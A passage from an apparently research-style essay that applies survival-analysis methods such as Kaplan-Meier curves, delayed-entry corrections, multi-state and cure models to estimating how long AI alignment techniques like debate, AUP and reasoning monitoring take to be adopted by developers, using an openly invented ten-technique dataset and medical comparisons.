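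The estimated share still waiting at year eight is $0.37 \times 0.515 \approx 0.19$, or 19%. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated so that it stays between 0% and 100%, is 6% to 69%. Even at year five, the interval is 19% to 81%. The data can't rule out a median lag well beyond ten years.

Clark and colleagues note that the interval is often very wide at the end of the curve, where few cases remain, and suggest it may be sensible to stop plotting before then. Someone estimating adoption lags should at least report how many techniques were still at risk when the curve crossed 50%, which was three in the invented data.

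These intervals cover only chance variation, so they would be just as wide if the compiler had chosen the ten techniques badly or missed an adoption.

### Techniques that drop out of view

Kaplan-Meier assumes that a technique no longer under observation has the same prospects of adoption as techniques of the same age that are still observed. Censoring that meets this condition is called uninformative. Ending observation of every technique on the same day in December 2026 is mostly harmless, because the date is unrelated to how promising any technique is.

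Lag estimates run into trouble when people stop tracking some techniques earlier than others. *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model* notes that a patient may drop out of a trial because their health is getting worse, or because they feel better and no longer need the trial's support. The paper calls the assumption untestable, since nobody observes what happens to patients after they leave.

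Losing track of an alignment technique can bias the lag estimate in either direction, depending on the reason. If a surveyor stops checking on a technique because it looks hopeless, assuming it is similar to the techniques still under observation makes the estimated lag too short. A company may instead stop publishing on a technique because it is preparing to use it, and the same assumption then makes the estimate too long.

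The first error is easy to make with dormant techniques. If a compiler stopped tracking each technique at its last paper before a quiet period, techniques would leave the dataset just when their prospects looked worst. The compiler should keep counting them as techniques that could still be adopted through the quiet years, and should search for adoption up to the same final date for all of them. This is possible because a neglected technique can still be looked up, unlike a patient who has left a trial.

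Another remedy is to give more weight to cases still under observation that resemble the ones that left. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes this method for patients who change hospitals because their treatment isn't working. It requires a model of which cases are likely to leave, and a few dozen techniques would be too few to fit one with much confidence.

Unannounced adoptions look like unfinished cases and are harder to correct for. Public health agencies have a similar problem with HIV diagnoses that reach them months late, and *Potential adjustment methodology for missing data and reporting delay* describes how they estimate the number not yet reported. They learn the usual delay from past reports and scale up the recent counts, but they also have to make assumptions about how the delay changes over time. For alignment techniques, there is almost no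 record of past delays, and companies now disclose less, so old delays would be a poor guide to new ones.

### Adoptions with a common cause

The usual calculations also treat the cases as independent, which is reasonable for cancer patients because one patient's relapse doesn't cause another's. That assumption is doubtful for alignment techniques, because a handful of companies make nearly all the adoption decisions and watch what the others do.

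A single event can also affect several techniques at once. The arrival of reasoning models affected both monitoring and process supervision, and OpenAI's accidents in 2026 prompted several safeguards. If five techniques reach frontier models because of one accident, they provide much less information about typical lags than five unrelated adoptions would.

Counting related proposals as independent cases overstates the evidence. Relative reachability and AUP are similar impact penalties, and the lack of capable agents probably held back both, so their long waits are not independent evidence. The same applies to MONA and the older proposal for process supervision if MONA is mostly a new version of it.

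Dependence between techniques mainly makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Ten techniques that share developers and causes might provide only as much information as four or five independent ones, and the interval was already very wide when all ten were treated as independent. Whoever compiles the data could group related techniques before calculating the uncertainty, though people would disagree about the groups.

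### When the hazard changes with the date

Kaplan-Meier works even if the hazard changes as a technique ages, but it assumes that techniques proposed in different years have the same chance of adoption at the same age. Clark and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail in long medical studies, because treatment and diagnosis improve while researchers are still recruiting patients.

The assumption that techniques of the same age are equally likely to be adopted, whatever the year, probably fails for alignment techniques because frontier models have changed so much. A technique that was five years old in 2023 was in a very different position from one that will be five years old in 2028.

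The later part of the curve relies most on older techniques. Any estimate of what happens after eight years must come from techniques proposed by 2018, because newer ones haven't been waiting that long. If adoption has become faster, the estimated median lag will be too long for a technique proposed today.

*Trial emulation and survival analysis for disease incidence registers* found the same difficulty in records of kidney transplants. Patients who entered the records recently probably had better prospects because treatment had improved, but researchers had observed them for less time, so earlier patients had too much influence on the estimate. The paper argues that an analysis has to adjust for calendar time or something closely related to it.

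A compiler could state which years the estimate describes and warn against applying it to other years. This would be more useful than drawing separate curves for techniques proposed before and after some date, because each half of the invented dataset would have only five cases, too few to tell a real change from chance.

A sudden change in demand can make historical lags almost useless for predicting future ones. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, written during the first year of the pandemic, discussed how the time from research to a vaccine might fall from 17 years to 17 months. People were receiving vaccines before that year ended. A serious accident with an AI system could similarly shorten the adoption lag for safety techniques, but only for those that already worked well enough to deploy.

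### Techniques noticed because they came back

People compiling a lag dataset also have to choose techniques without knowing how they turned out. They usually work backward, so they are more likely to remember a proposal from 2018 if people were discussing it again in 2026. This can bias the estimated lag in either direction, depending on what brought the technique to their attention.

A list of techniques that went quiet and revived excludes any that developers adopted after, say, two years, because those never went quiet. Every technique on the list therefore went unadopted until its revival. Counting the years before revival as time when adoption could have been observed makes the lag look too long.

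Alligon and colleagues give a well-known example of this mistake. One study reported that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But winners had to live long enough to win, while the others could die at any age. A later analysis of the data found no significant difference.

Statisticians call this left truncation, or delayed entry. It is common in studies that start following patients after diagnosis, because patients who died before follow-up began are missing. In *Negative-Control Calibration and E-Value Bounding of Cancer-Survivor Mortality Contrasts*, a 2026 study, cancer survivors joined a median of eight years after diagnosis, so the sample contained too many people with slow-growing disease. *Prevalent cases in observational studies of cancer survival* gives the standard correction, which is to count people as at risk only while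 researchers are following them.

Suppose that, in the invented dataset, H and J came to notice only because interest in them revived, H after six years and J after seven. The compiler would still measure both lags from the proposal date, but would leave H out of the number at risk before year six and J out before year seven.

| Years from proposal | At risk, uncorrected | Share not yet adopted | At risk, corrected | Share not yet adopted |
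|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.80 | 7 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.37 | 3 | 0.27 |

The median falls from eight years to five, although no proposal or adoption date has changed. In a simulation with a true median of 25, Alligon and colleagues got 31.3 when they ignored delayed entry and 24.4 when they corrected for it. They caution that the correction can be unstable if few cases are at risk early on, since an error there affects every later estimate.

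The correction also assumes that a revived technique like H, once it enters at six years, has the same prospects as any other unadopted technique of that age. But people have just started working on H again, so its prospects are probably better than those of a technique that is still neglected, and the corrected lag could be too short.

Including a technique because someone noticed its adoption causes the opposite bias. Someone who learns about reasoning monitoring from OpenAI's 2026 documents and traces it back to Lanham's post adds a success to the dataset, which still omits the many forum proposals from 2022 that were never adopted. Delayed entry cannot correct this, because the technique would enter when it was adopted and contribute no time at risk.

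Data that include only finished cases are right-truncated. Early in an epidemic, for example, researchers may see only infections that have already caused symptoms and miss those with long incubation periods. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* reports that studies rarely handled such problems correctly and that the resulting errors were large enough to affect later work.

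The best protection is to start with a list made before the outcomes were known and follow every entry. The early editions of the Shallow review could provide such a list, once a compiler had separated techniques from teams and broad aims. Lanham's approach was in the December 2024 edition, almost two years before OpenAI documented its use. A compiler using that edition could start following the approach when it was two years and four months old, along with the other techniques listed then.

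### The 17-year figure in medicine

The best-known estimate of adoption lag in any field is probably that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice. Funders use such estimates. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) cites an estimate that the health benefits from British research on heart disease gave an annual return of 13% if the lag was 10 years and 6% if it was 25.

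The usual source for the 17 years is a 2000 article by Balas and Boren, in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*. They took nine procedures, such as flu vaccination and mammography, and looked up the date of an important trial for each and how widely doctors were using the procedure some years later. Dividing use by years gave an average increase of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that rate, a procedure would take

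$$\frac{50}{3.2} \approx 15.6 \text{ years}$$

to reach half of the patients who should receive it. Adding about a year for journals to review and publish the research brings the total to roughly 17.

Five of the nine procedures had not reached 50% use, so their lags were right-censored. Balas and Boren in effect estimated those lags by assuming that use would keep growing in a straight line. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached only 20% use about 18 years after the trial, so on this assumption they would reach 50% at 45 years. Cholesterol screening would have taken about eight and a half years.

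Averaging the growth rates before calculating the lag also favours the fast procedures. Projecting each procedure's uptake along its own straight line, using the dates of the sources cited for it, gives a mean lag of about 20 years instead of 15.6. Neither number is reliable, since uptake may speed up, slow down or stop before it reaches half of patients.

The 17-year figure also combines stages from different studies. One stage, from publication of trials to expert recommendations, took six to 13 years, but the total used a figure near the bottom of that range. Morris and colleagues calculate that using the full range would give a total of 17 to 23 years. They found two other sources that gave 17 years, but one had traced citations in research on newborn babies and the other gave it as the upper limit for developing a drug. They suggest that estimates may converge because very long lags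 are hard to trace in the records, in which case the estimates would partly reflect the limits of those records.

People often quote the 17 years together with another number, that only 14% of research ever benefits patients. Green (2014), in *Closing the chasm between research and practice*, explains where the 14% comes from. About 18% of results are never submitted to a journal, 46% of submissions are lost before acceptance, 35% of published papers were missing from databases, and half of the rest never reach a systematic review:

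$$0.82 \times 0.54 \times 0.65 \times 0.50 \approx 0.14$$

The 17-year figure therefore covers only the research that was eventually adopted. The other 86% has no recorded adoption date, and adding up the stages leaves it out.

A much larger recent dataset shows how misleading it can be to estimate lag from finished cases alone. In *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2023) checked which papers were cited in UpToDate, a reference work doctors use while treating patients. Half of the cited papers appeared there within a year of publication, but in every specialty at least 97% of papers were not cited during the study. The median lag of one year is therefore correct for the papers that were cited but would be a very poor forecast for a new paper.

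Better evidence comes from starting with promising findings and following them forward. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003) followed 101 laboratory findings from 1979 to 1983 whose authors had clearly said they could lead to new treatments or ways to prevent disease. By October 2002, 27 had led to a published randomised trial and five to a licensed use. Because 96 of the 101 were still unlicensed after about 20 years, the median lag to licensing could not be observed. A study that looked back from only the five licensed uses would have produced a median.

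Studies that work backward give precise numbers. *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* cites a median of 24 years between a discovery and the first highly cited human study, but that figure covers only discoveries that led to such a study.

In the forward study, findings with an industry author progressed to clinical testing about eight times as fast as the others, with a plausible range of three to 19 times. Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises*, inferred that companies mostly develop ideas they were involved with from the beginning. A single curve for all 101 findings would have hidden this difference. Alignment techniques may differ in a similar way, but the few cases here don't fit the pattern neatly. OpenAI researchers proposed debate, which still has no documented adoption, while OpenAI adopted a form of monitoring that Lanham had first described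 in a forum post.

The 17-year figure is still cited despite these problems. In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) examined 135 papers from 2024 and early 2025 that cited Balas and Boren. Of these, 77 mentioned the 17-year gap, and some of those presented it as a current estimate.

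## Four ways to score a revived technique

When a technique goes dormant and returns, an analyst has to decide how to handle the dormant years. The analyst can count them, start measuring again after them, leave them out, or treat dormancy as a state with its own rates of entry and exit. In the invented dataset of ten techniques, this choice can change the median lag from eight years to five.

Suppose that researchers worked on Technique H for three years after its proposal, ignored it for the next four, and then took it up again. A developer adopted it a year later, eight years after the proposal. The other nine techniques were never dormant.

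### A single clock from the proposal

The simplest rule is to measure lag from the proposal date and include the dormant years. H's lag is then eight years, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate is the one already calculated, with a median of eight years.

The single clock measures the time from a technique's specification to its adoption. It doesn't require deciding whether the technique was dormant, so a missing paper or a different dormancy threshold doesn't change the result.

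It can't distinguish eight years of steady work from four years of work and four of neglect. It also gives the same forecast for any two techniques of the same age, even if one has a busy research community and the other has had no papers for three years.

### Restarting the clock at revival

The second rule splits H into two entries, which brings the dataset to 11. The first runs from the proposal to year 3, where it is right-censored. The second runs from the revival to adoption one year later.

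| Years on the clock | At risk | Adopted | Calculation | Share not yet adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 2 (A and H's second entry) | 1 × 9/11 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 (B) | 0.82 × 8/9 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 (D) | 0.73 × 6/7 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 (F) | 0.62 × 3/4 | 0.47 |

The share falls below 0.5 at year 5, so the median is five years. H had the longest lag of any adopted technique, but now ties with A for the shortest. If a developer revived a forgotten technique and adopted it in the same announcement, the second entry would have a lag of zero.

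The rule also breaks the assumption that censoring is unrelated to a technique's prospects, because it ends H's first entry when people lose interest in it. For the next four years H had almost no chance of adoption, while the techniques still under observation had a reasonable one.

The calculation still assumes that H would have done as well as they did. Four entries remain at year 5, when developers adopt F, so the estimate in effect counts a quarter of H's first entry as adopted that year. Nobody was working on H then, and it had three more years to wait.

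*A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* advises analysts who suspect this problem in medical data to find out what predicts loss to follow-up, then check whether the same factors predict the outcome. An analyst who restarts the clock has little to investigate, because they have chosen to censor techniques when interest in them collapses.

Restarting the clock is reasonable when measuring how long revived techniques take to reach adoption after their revival. The analyst would then plot only the second entries on the curve. In the invented data, that leaves one case, H, with a lag of one year.

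### Counting only active years

A third rule pauses the clock while a technique is dormant. H has three active years before its dormancy and one after, so its lag is four years.

| Active years | At risk | Adopted | Calculation | Share not yet adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 (A) | 1 × 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 (B) | 0.90 × 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 (D) | 0.80 × 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 (H) | 0.69 × 5/6 | 0.57 |
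| 5 | 4 | 1 (F) | 0.57 × 3/4 | 0.43 |

Observation of E also ended at year 4. By convention, E still counts as at risk when developers adopt H, and leaves just afterward.

The median is again five years, but the two curves differ. After one year, 82% of entries are still waiting under the restarted clock and 90% under the active-years clock, because the latter no longer treats H as a quick success. Assuming a constant hazard, both rules give a median of 6.2 years, because both count five adoptions in 45 years of waiting. The single clock gives 6.8 years.

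Active years measure how long a technique was under development, which can be much shorter than the wait for adoption. A planner who read "five years" as a calendar forecast would have expected H to be adopted during what turned out to be its dormant period.

The result also depends heavily on the publication record. If the compiler had missed a paper on H published five and a half years after the proposal, adding it would shorten the dormant period from 48 months to 30 and raise H's lag from four years to five and a half.

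Techniques that never revive cause a less obvious problem for the active-years clock. If H had stayed dormant, its clock would have stopped at three years, and the calculation would have treated H as censored at that point. The restarted clock causes the same error, and the active-years clock avoids it only for techniques that revive.

### Separate rates for dormancy, revival and adoption

The fourth rule keeps the dormant years but models them separately. It uses a multi-state model, which estimates a rate for each kind of move between states. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (2025) includes a version for illnesses that can resolve and return, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Patients move between healthy and ill until they die. An alignment technique can similarly move between active and dormant until a developer adopts it.

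There are three rates, each per year:

- $a$, the rate at which developers adopt active techniques
- $d$, the rate at which active techniques fall dormant
- $r$, the rate at which dormant techniques revive

Patients can die in either state, but in the model developers can adopt a technique only while it is active. This is true by definition under the 24-month rule, because a document describing a developer's use of a technique counts as a substantive output and ends the dormancy.

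Let $T_A$ be the expected time to adoption for an active technique and $T_D$ the expected time for a dormant one. An active technique leaves its state at the combined rate $a + d$, so it stays there for $1/(a+d)$ years on average. Its next move is into dormancy with probability $d/(a+d)$. A dormant technique waits $1/r$ years on average and is then active again. Therefore

$$T_A = \frac{1}{a+d} + \frac{d}{a+d}\,T_D, \qquad T_D = \frac{1}{r} + T_A$$

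Substituting the second equation into the first and multiplying by $a+d$ gives

$$(a+d)\,T_A = 1 + \frac{d}{r} + d\,T_A$$

The term $d\,T_A$ cancels, which leaves

$$T_A = \frac{1 + d/r}{a}$$

With $a = 0.2$, a technique spends five active years on average before adoption. With $d = 0.2$ as well, it falls dormant once on average in that time. If $r = 0.1$, each dormant spell lasts ten years on average, so the average time to adoption is 15 years.

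| Rate of falling dormant ($d$) | Rate of revival ($r$) | Mean wait, active technique | Median wait, active technique | Mean wait, dormant technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none needed | 5 years | 3.5 years | none |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 10 years | 5.3 years | 15 years |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 15 years | 6.1 years | 25 years |

Halving the revival rate adds five years to the mean but less than one to the median. At these rates, half of all techniques reach adoption without ever falling dormant, so slower revivals barely change the median. They greatly lengthen the wait for the other half, which raises the mean. A mean from this formula is therefore not comparable to a Kaplan-Meier median.

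To estimate the rates, an analyst divides the number of moves by the years spent in the state they start from. The invented data have five adoptions and one fall into dormancy in 45 active years, and one revival in four dormant years:

$$a = \frac{5}{45}, \quad d = \frac{1}{45}, \quad r = \frac{1}{4}, \qquad T_A = 9.8 \text{ years}$$

If its hazard is constant, the single clock gives the same mean of 9.8 years, which is 49 years of waiting divided by five adoptions. The two methods agree whenever every dormant technique in the data has revived. If J had instead gone dormant at year 6 and stayed dormant, the multi-state estimate would rise to 11.4 years, but the single clock would still give 9.8 because it does not depend on J's state.

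The formula requires constant rates. It also assumes that the next move depends only on the present state, a property that *A review of multistate modelling approaches in monitoring disease progression* describes as memory loss. Both assumptions are doubtful here. Whatever revived a technique may also make developers more eager to use it, and a technique dormant for ten years may be less likely to return than one dormant for two.

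*Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* describes more flexible models. A clock-forward approach measures time from the first state, while a clock-reset approach restarts at zero in each new state. The paper suggests testing whether a case's history matters by adding it to the model.

*Exploring different research questions via complex multi-state models* combines the two clocks to study women with breast cancer who start and stop taking antidepressants. The rate of death can depend on time since the start of follow-up, while the rates of stopping or restarting medication can depend on time since the last change. For alignment techniques, the adoption rate could depend on time since proposal, and the revival rate could depend on time since the technique went quiet. But a dataset with one revival can't show whether the revival rate changes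 over time, so it can support constant rates at most.

### When a variant is the same technique

Every rule depends on which later work counts as part of the original technique. Mistaking a new method for a revival makes the measured dormancy too short, and counting that method's use as adoption can make the measured lag too short. The 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* said that the field had no common knowledge of what had been abandoned or renamed, or of how projects were related.

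A compiler can compare the later procedure with the original text and reach one of three verdicts:

- It is the same technique if it carries out the original procedure and changes only parts that the text leaves open, such as the model, the task or the source of the scores.
- It is a new technique if it replaces a step that the original relied on to work. It gets its own proposal date and a link to its parent.
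- Only the problem has returned if the work shares the original aim but none of the procedure.

A technique's name is little help in deciding whether a company has adopted it. Elasky and colleagues distinguish debate before a judge from a different method, also called debate, in which several models discuss a question and take a majority vote. A company that used the voting method would not have adopted the 2018 proposal, even if it called its system "debate".

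Google DeepMind's training runs use the same technique as the 2018 game, because the players still compete for a judge's verdict, though only one of them proposes an answer. Kenton and colleagues point out that the players' rewards add up to a constant instead of zero, which doesn't change the best strategies. The version that Elasky and colleagues tested is a new technique, because the critic may agree with the proposer and both can win.

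MONA is also a new technique. A team following DeepMind's 2022 paper on process supervision would not have built MONA's main safeguard, which stops later rewards from influencing earlier actions.

Process supervision and reasoning monitoring also need separate entries, even though both involve checking a model's reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, warns in an issue brief that process supervision may require training the chain of thought, which could make it harder to monitor. Adopting one technique could therefore delay or weaken the other, and a combined entry would hide this.

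Impact penalties are harder to classify. Overman and Bayati adapted AUP by replacing its learned values with overseers' scores, but their definition allows a score to be a learned value for some other goal. If every score were of that kind, the penalty would be AUP's without the division that puts penalties on a common scale. By this test their method is the same technique, though someone compiling the cases could reasonably disagree, since the coding experiment used reviews by a language model.

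*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (January 2025) is an earlier and stronger candidate for AUP's revival. It penalises an agent for side effects by estimating the values of states in imagined situations and comparing them with the stepwise inaction baseline. Like AUP, it uses learned values and a comparison with doing nothing, but it penalises only changes for the worse, whereas AUP also penalises gains in ability. Counting it moves the end of AUP's dormancy from May 2026 to January 2025 and shortens the gap from 47 months to 31, which is still long enough to count as dormancy.

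A passing assessment of old work would not end a technique's dormant period. For example, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes AUP and relative reachability in a policy argument and says they are limited to simple environments because they require an observable state of the world.

Most work on side effects in language-model agents shows only that the problem has returned. *Small agents should know what their tools do* discusses three examples, none of which subtracts a penalty for side effects. ToolEmu uses a language model to imitate an agent's tools so that testers can see risky actions without the consequences. R-Judge tests whether a model recognises risky behaviour in a record of an agent's actions. A common protocol for connecting agents to tools lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are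 only advisory.

The test can be applied too strictly or too loosely. If every improvement made a new technique, almost no original proposal would ever count as adopted, since developers rarely use a method exactly as published. If any resemblance were enough, nearly every safeguard would count as the adoption of some old idea. Suppose a developer had started using Overman and Bayati's method in December 2026. The lag would be seven years and ten months if the method counted as a form of AUP, but seven months if it counted as a new technique, in which case AUP would still be unadopted.

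### The records under each rule

One adoption date also needs correcting, because OpenAI had described monitoring reasoning in working systems before its September 2026 statements about Astra. ScatterAI's *OpenAI's Internal Coding Agents Are Already Being Monitored for Misalignment in Production* (2026), a newsletter item from 19 March, reports that OpenAI had published details of chain-of-thought monitoring on coding agents it was already running internally. This lowers the upper limit on the lag, measured from Lanham's post of 3 August 2022, from four years and one month to three years and seven months.

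The table gives all records up to December 2026. A plus sign means that the technique was still unadopted when that entry ended.

| Technique | Proposed | Dormant | Adopted | Single clock | Restarted clock | Active years only | Multi-state record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | May 2018 | Never | None established | 8y 7m+ | 8y 7m+ | 8y 7m+ | Active throughout |
| Process supervision | November 2022 | Never | July 2024 | 1y 8m | 1y 8m | 1y 8m | Active 1y 8m, then adopted |
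| Reasoning monitoring | August 2022 | Never | By March 2026 | At most 3y 7m | At most 3y 7m | At most 3y 7m | Active up to 3y 7m, then adopted |
| Relative reachability | June 2018 | Since January 2021 | None established | 8y 6m+ | 2y 7m+ | 2y 7m+ | Active 2y 7m, then dormant 5y 11m |
| AUP | February 2019 | June 2022 to January 2025 | None established | 7y 10m+ | 3y 4m+, then 1y 11m+ | 5y 3m+ | Active 3y 4m, dormant 2y 7m, active 1y 11m |

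The choice of scoring rule doesn't affect the results for debate, process supervision or reasoning monitoring, because none of them was ever dormant under the 24-month rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* appeared in November 2026, so debate was still active at the end of the period studied.

Under a 12-month threshold, only debate's longest gap, of 16 months, would count as dormancy, which would change its scores. The restarted clock would give two unfinished entries, one of two years and seven months and one of four years and eight months. The active-years clock would give seven years and three months.

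Relative reachability is an example of how misleading the restarted and active-years clocks can be. Its last substantive analysis on record is the January 2021 critique by Lindner and colleagues. Both clocks stop there, so they treat a proposal that has gone eight and a half years without adoption as if observation had ended after 31 months.

AUP's scores depend on the verdicts about the two later papers:

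| Papers counted as AUP | Dormant | Single clock | Restarted clock | Active years only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 and May 2026 | 2y 7m | 7y 10m+ | 3y 4m+, then 1y 11m+ | 5y 3m+ |
| May 2026 only | 3y 11m | 7y 10m+ | 3y 4m+, then 7m+ | 3y 11m+ |
| Neither | 4y 6m, still dormant | 7y 10m+ | 3y 4m+ | 3y 4m+ |

The single clock gives the same answer each time, because the disagreement is about dormancy and not about adoption.

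The table contains enough data to calculate the three rates, but the estimates are unreliable. The five techniques had two adoptions and two falls into dormancy in about 21.7 active years, and one revival in 8.5 dormant years, so the formula gives an expected wait of about 19 years. Adding RLHF, which was active for five years and five months before its adoption under the strict rule, reduces that to about 15. If neither later AUP paper counts as a revival, the estimated revival rate is zero and the expected wait is infinite. Most of these techniques are also in the table because they seemed to have faded and returned, so they are a poor sample of alignment proposals in general.

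### Which rule answers which question

*Multi-state models and arthroplasty histories after unilateral total hip arthroplasties*, a study of hip-replacement records, recommends modeling events that fit the research question and choosing the time scale carefully. Funders, forecasters and historians ask different questions about adoption lags.

A funder deciding whether a new proposal could be in use before a certain date needs calendar time, so should start with the single clock. To decide whether to back a technique that has just revived, the funder needs to know how long past revivals took to reach adoption. The restarted clock gives this as long as the analyst excludes first attempts from the curve.

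The multi-state model can help a funder choose between kinds of support. In the 15-year example, either halving the rate of falling dormant or doubling the revival rate reduces the mean wait to 10 years, while doubling the adoption rate reduces it to 7.5. Keeping two researchers at work on a neglected technique may still be the better choice, because it could cost far less than making the technique attractive to developers. But the model probably overstates the benefit of such grants, because it assumes that the work they keep alive has the same chance of adoption as work that people would have done anyway.

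Forecasters should use the multi-state model when they have enough data for it, because a technique's chance of adoption depends heavily on whether it is active or dormant. At the rates in the 15-year example, an active technique has a 46% chance of adoption within five years and a dormant one has a 12% chance. A single clock would give two techniques of the same age the same chance. If the data include only a handful of revivals, forecasters could use the single clock and adjust the result by judgement for dormant techniques.

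The whole sequence of dates is more useful to historians than any one lag. The single clock measures how long an idea was available, and the active-years clock measures roughly how long people were developing it. But active years are a crude measure of effort, because the clock counts the same amount of time for one paper every 23 months as for a team of 20. A historian should therefore also count the papers and the people who wrote them.

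### A coding protocol

Any of these scores can be recalculated if the compiler records dates and verdicts instead of finished lags. The following steps are enough for a small dataset:

1. Record the proposal date and the text that supplies it. Keep earlier suggestions and their dates in a separate field.
2. List every substantive output with its date, who produced it and what it did. Search for the procedure under other names as well. Ought's work on process supervision, for example, appears in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* under Elicit, the name the organisation later took.
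3. Mark each later variant as the same technique, a new technique or a return of the problem alone. Write a sentence explaining the verdict, and flag the doubtful ones. Don't rely on catalogue headings for this, because Arb Research splits and merges agendas from year to year.
4. Calculate dormant periods from the list of outputs, with the threshold as a setting that anyone can change.
5. Record adoption as a range. The end is the first document that shows a developer using the technique, and the start is the last date when there is good evidence that it wasn't. Note the developer and how closely its method matches the proposal.
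6. Record when and why the technique came to the compiler's notice, so that others can correct for delayed entry.
7. Use the same final date for every technique, including the ones that seem to be dead.

Two people should make the identity verdicts separately and publish their disagreements. For AUP, a reader who rejects the January 2025 paper could then change one entry in the list and recalculate the dormant period and all four scores.

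## Whether a stalled technique is waiting or finished

Debate, relative reachability and AUP are all right-censored, and would be even if no developer was ever going to use them. Dates alone therefore can't show whether a stalled technique is still waiting for adoption or is finished.

### The case that they are only waiting

The argument that "stalled" usually means "not adopted yet" has four premises:

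1. Nobody has seen a stalled technique fail for good. Observers know only that its lag is longer than the time elapsed so far.
2. Successful techniques can take years. RLHF took five years and five months under the strict rule.
3. Most alignment techniques are young, so few have had much longer than that.
4. Models and needs change quickly, and a change can make an old technique usable.

The lack of a final failure is no evidence that a technique will succeed, since a hopeless technique wouldn't have one either. RLHF's long lag is a good reason for patience with a proposal from 2022, but a weaker one for patience with debate, which has already waited over three years longer than RLHF did. The argument that a stalled technique may return therefore rests mostly on changing conditions, along with an unstated assumption that few techniques are beyond help.

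Medicine gives some reason to doubt the assumption that stalled techniques are waiting to be adopted. Of the 101 promising laboratory findings in the 2003 follow-up study, 96 had no licensed use after about 20 years. Some of those may have been waiting, but it would be odd to assume that nearly all were.

### How a technique can be finished

A technique is finished if someone has shown that it doesn't work, if another method does the same thing better, or if AI systems no longer have the features it depends on. Clear examples of finished techniques are hard to find.

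The problem of obfuscated arguments comes closest to a refutation of debate. It defeated a claim about how much debate could establish, but Google DeepMind later got useful results from debate as a training method without relying on that claim.

A technique that has been replaced can also return. OpenAI replaced the imitation method behind davinci-002 with reinforcement learning, but less than two years later Meta used a close relative of the imitation method to train Llama 3.

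A related method can also do part of a technique's job. A quantiliser, for example, is a proposed agent that picks at random from the best few percent of the actions a trusted policy might take, instead of searching for the best one. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Developers use this penalty largely to keep the model's text from degenerating, but it also limits the search in a similar way. Under the identity test, the penalty is a different technique, so quantilisers remain unadopted, but developers have less reason to adopt them.

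Relative reachability is the best example of a technique whose original setting fell out of use. Its exact form needs a list of every possible state, which an agent working on the open internet doesn't have.

### Signs that separate the two groups

| Question | Suggests waiting | Suggests finished |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped the work? | A missing condition, such as capable models | A result showing that the method can't do its job |
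| What does the job now? | Nothing does it well | A cheaper method does it well |
| Do current AI systems fit its assumptions? | Yes, or someone can relax them | No, and the method doesn't work without them |
| What happened when people tried again? | Results improved with better models | It failed even though the old obstacle had gone |

By these signs, debate is probably waiting. Its results improved with better models, and researchers are working on its main remaining problem, a critic that manipulates the judge. MONA is also probably waiting, since its proposers don't recommend it for today's systems. Relative reachability looks finished in its exact form. AUP is harder to classify, because Overman and Bayati relaxed its assumptions but gave up most of the agent's usefulness to reach a low rate of harm.

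Continuing research is a weak sign that a technique will be adopted. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a forum post on the state of AI safety, says that people still work on several ambitious agendas, including non-agentic AI scientists, but that none has succeeded in a big way. A failed attempt can also be a weak sign that a technique won't be adopted. DeepSeek rejected process reward models without publishing figures, half a year after Meta documented using them.

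### A model with a "never" group

Statisticians use cure models for data in which some cases never reach the event being studied. The name comes from cancer studies, where the patients who never relapse are those whom treatment has cured. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits the standard version to Boag in 1949 and Berkson and Gage in 1952. Lenders have a similar problem, since most borrowers never default.

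For alignment techniques, let $\pi$ be the share that developers will never adopt. The share not yet adopted after $t$ years is

$$S(t) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,S_u(t)$$

where $S_u(t)$ is the share still waiting among techniques that developers will eventually adopt. If those techniques have a constant hazard and an average lag of $m$ years, then $S_u(t) = e^{-t/m}$, and

$$P(\text{never} \mid \text{not adopted by } t) = \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,e^{-t/m}}$$

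Suppose developers will never adopt 40 out of 100 techniques and will adopt the other 60 after an average lag of six years. After five years, about 26 of the 60 are still waiting, so 40 of the 66 unadopted techniques, or 61%, will never be adopted. After ten years, only 11 of the 60 are still waiting, and the share that will never be adopted rises to 40 out of 51, or 78%.

| Years without adoption | Chance of never being adopted | Chance of adoption in the next five years |
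|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 34% |
| 5 | 61% | 22% |
| 10 | 78% | 12% |
| 15 | 89% | 6% |

In this example, an adoptable technique has a 57% chance of being adopted in any five-year period, no matter how long it has already waited. But as developers adopt these techniques, the hopeless ones make up a growing share of those left.

This chance depends heavily on the average lag and the share of techniques that are never adopted. If techniques that are eventually adopted took 15 years on average instead of six, a technique still unadopted after ten years would have a 56% chance of never being adopted. If the average were six years but only 10% of techniques were never adopted, the chance would be 37%.

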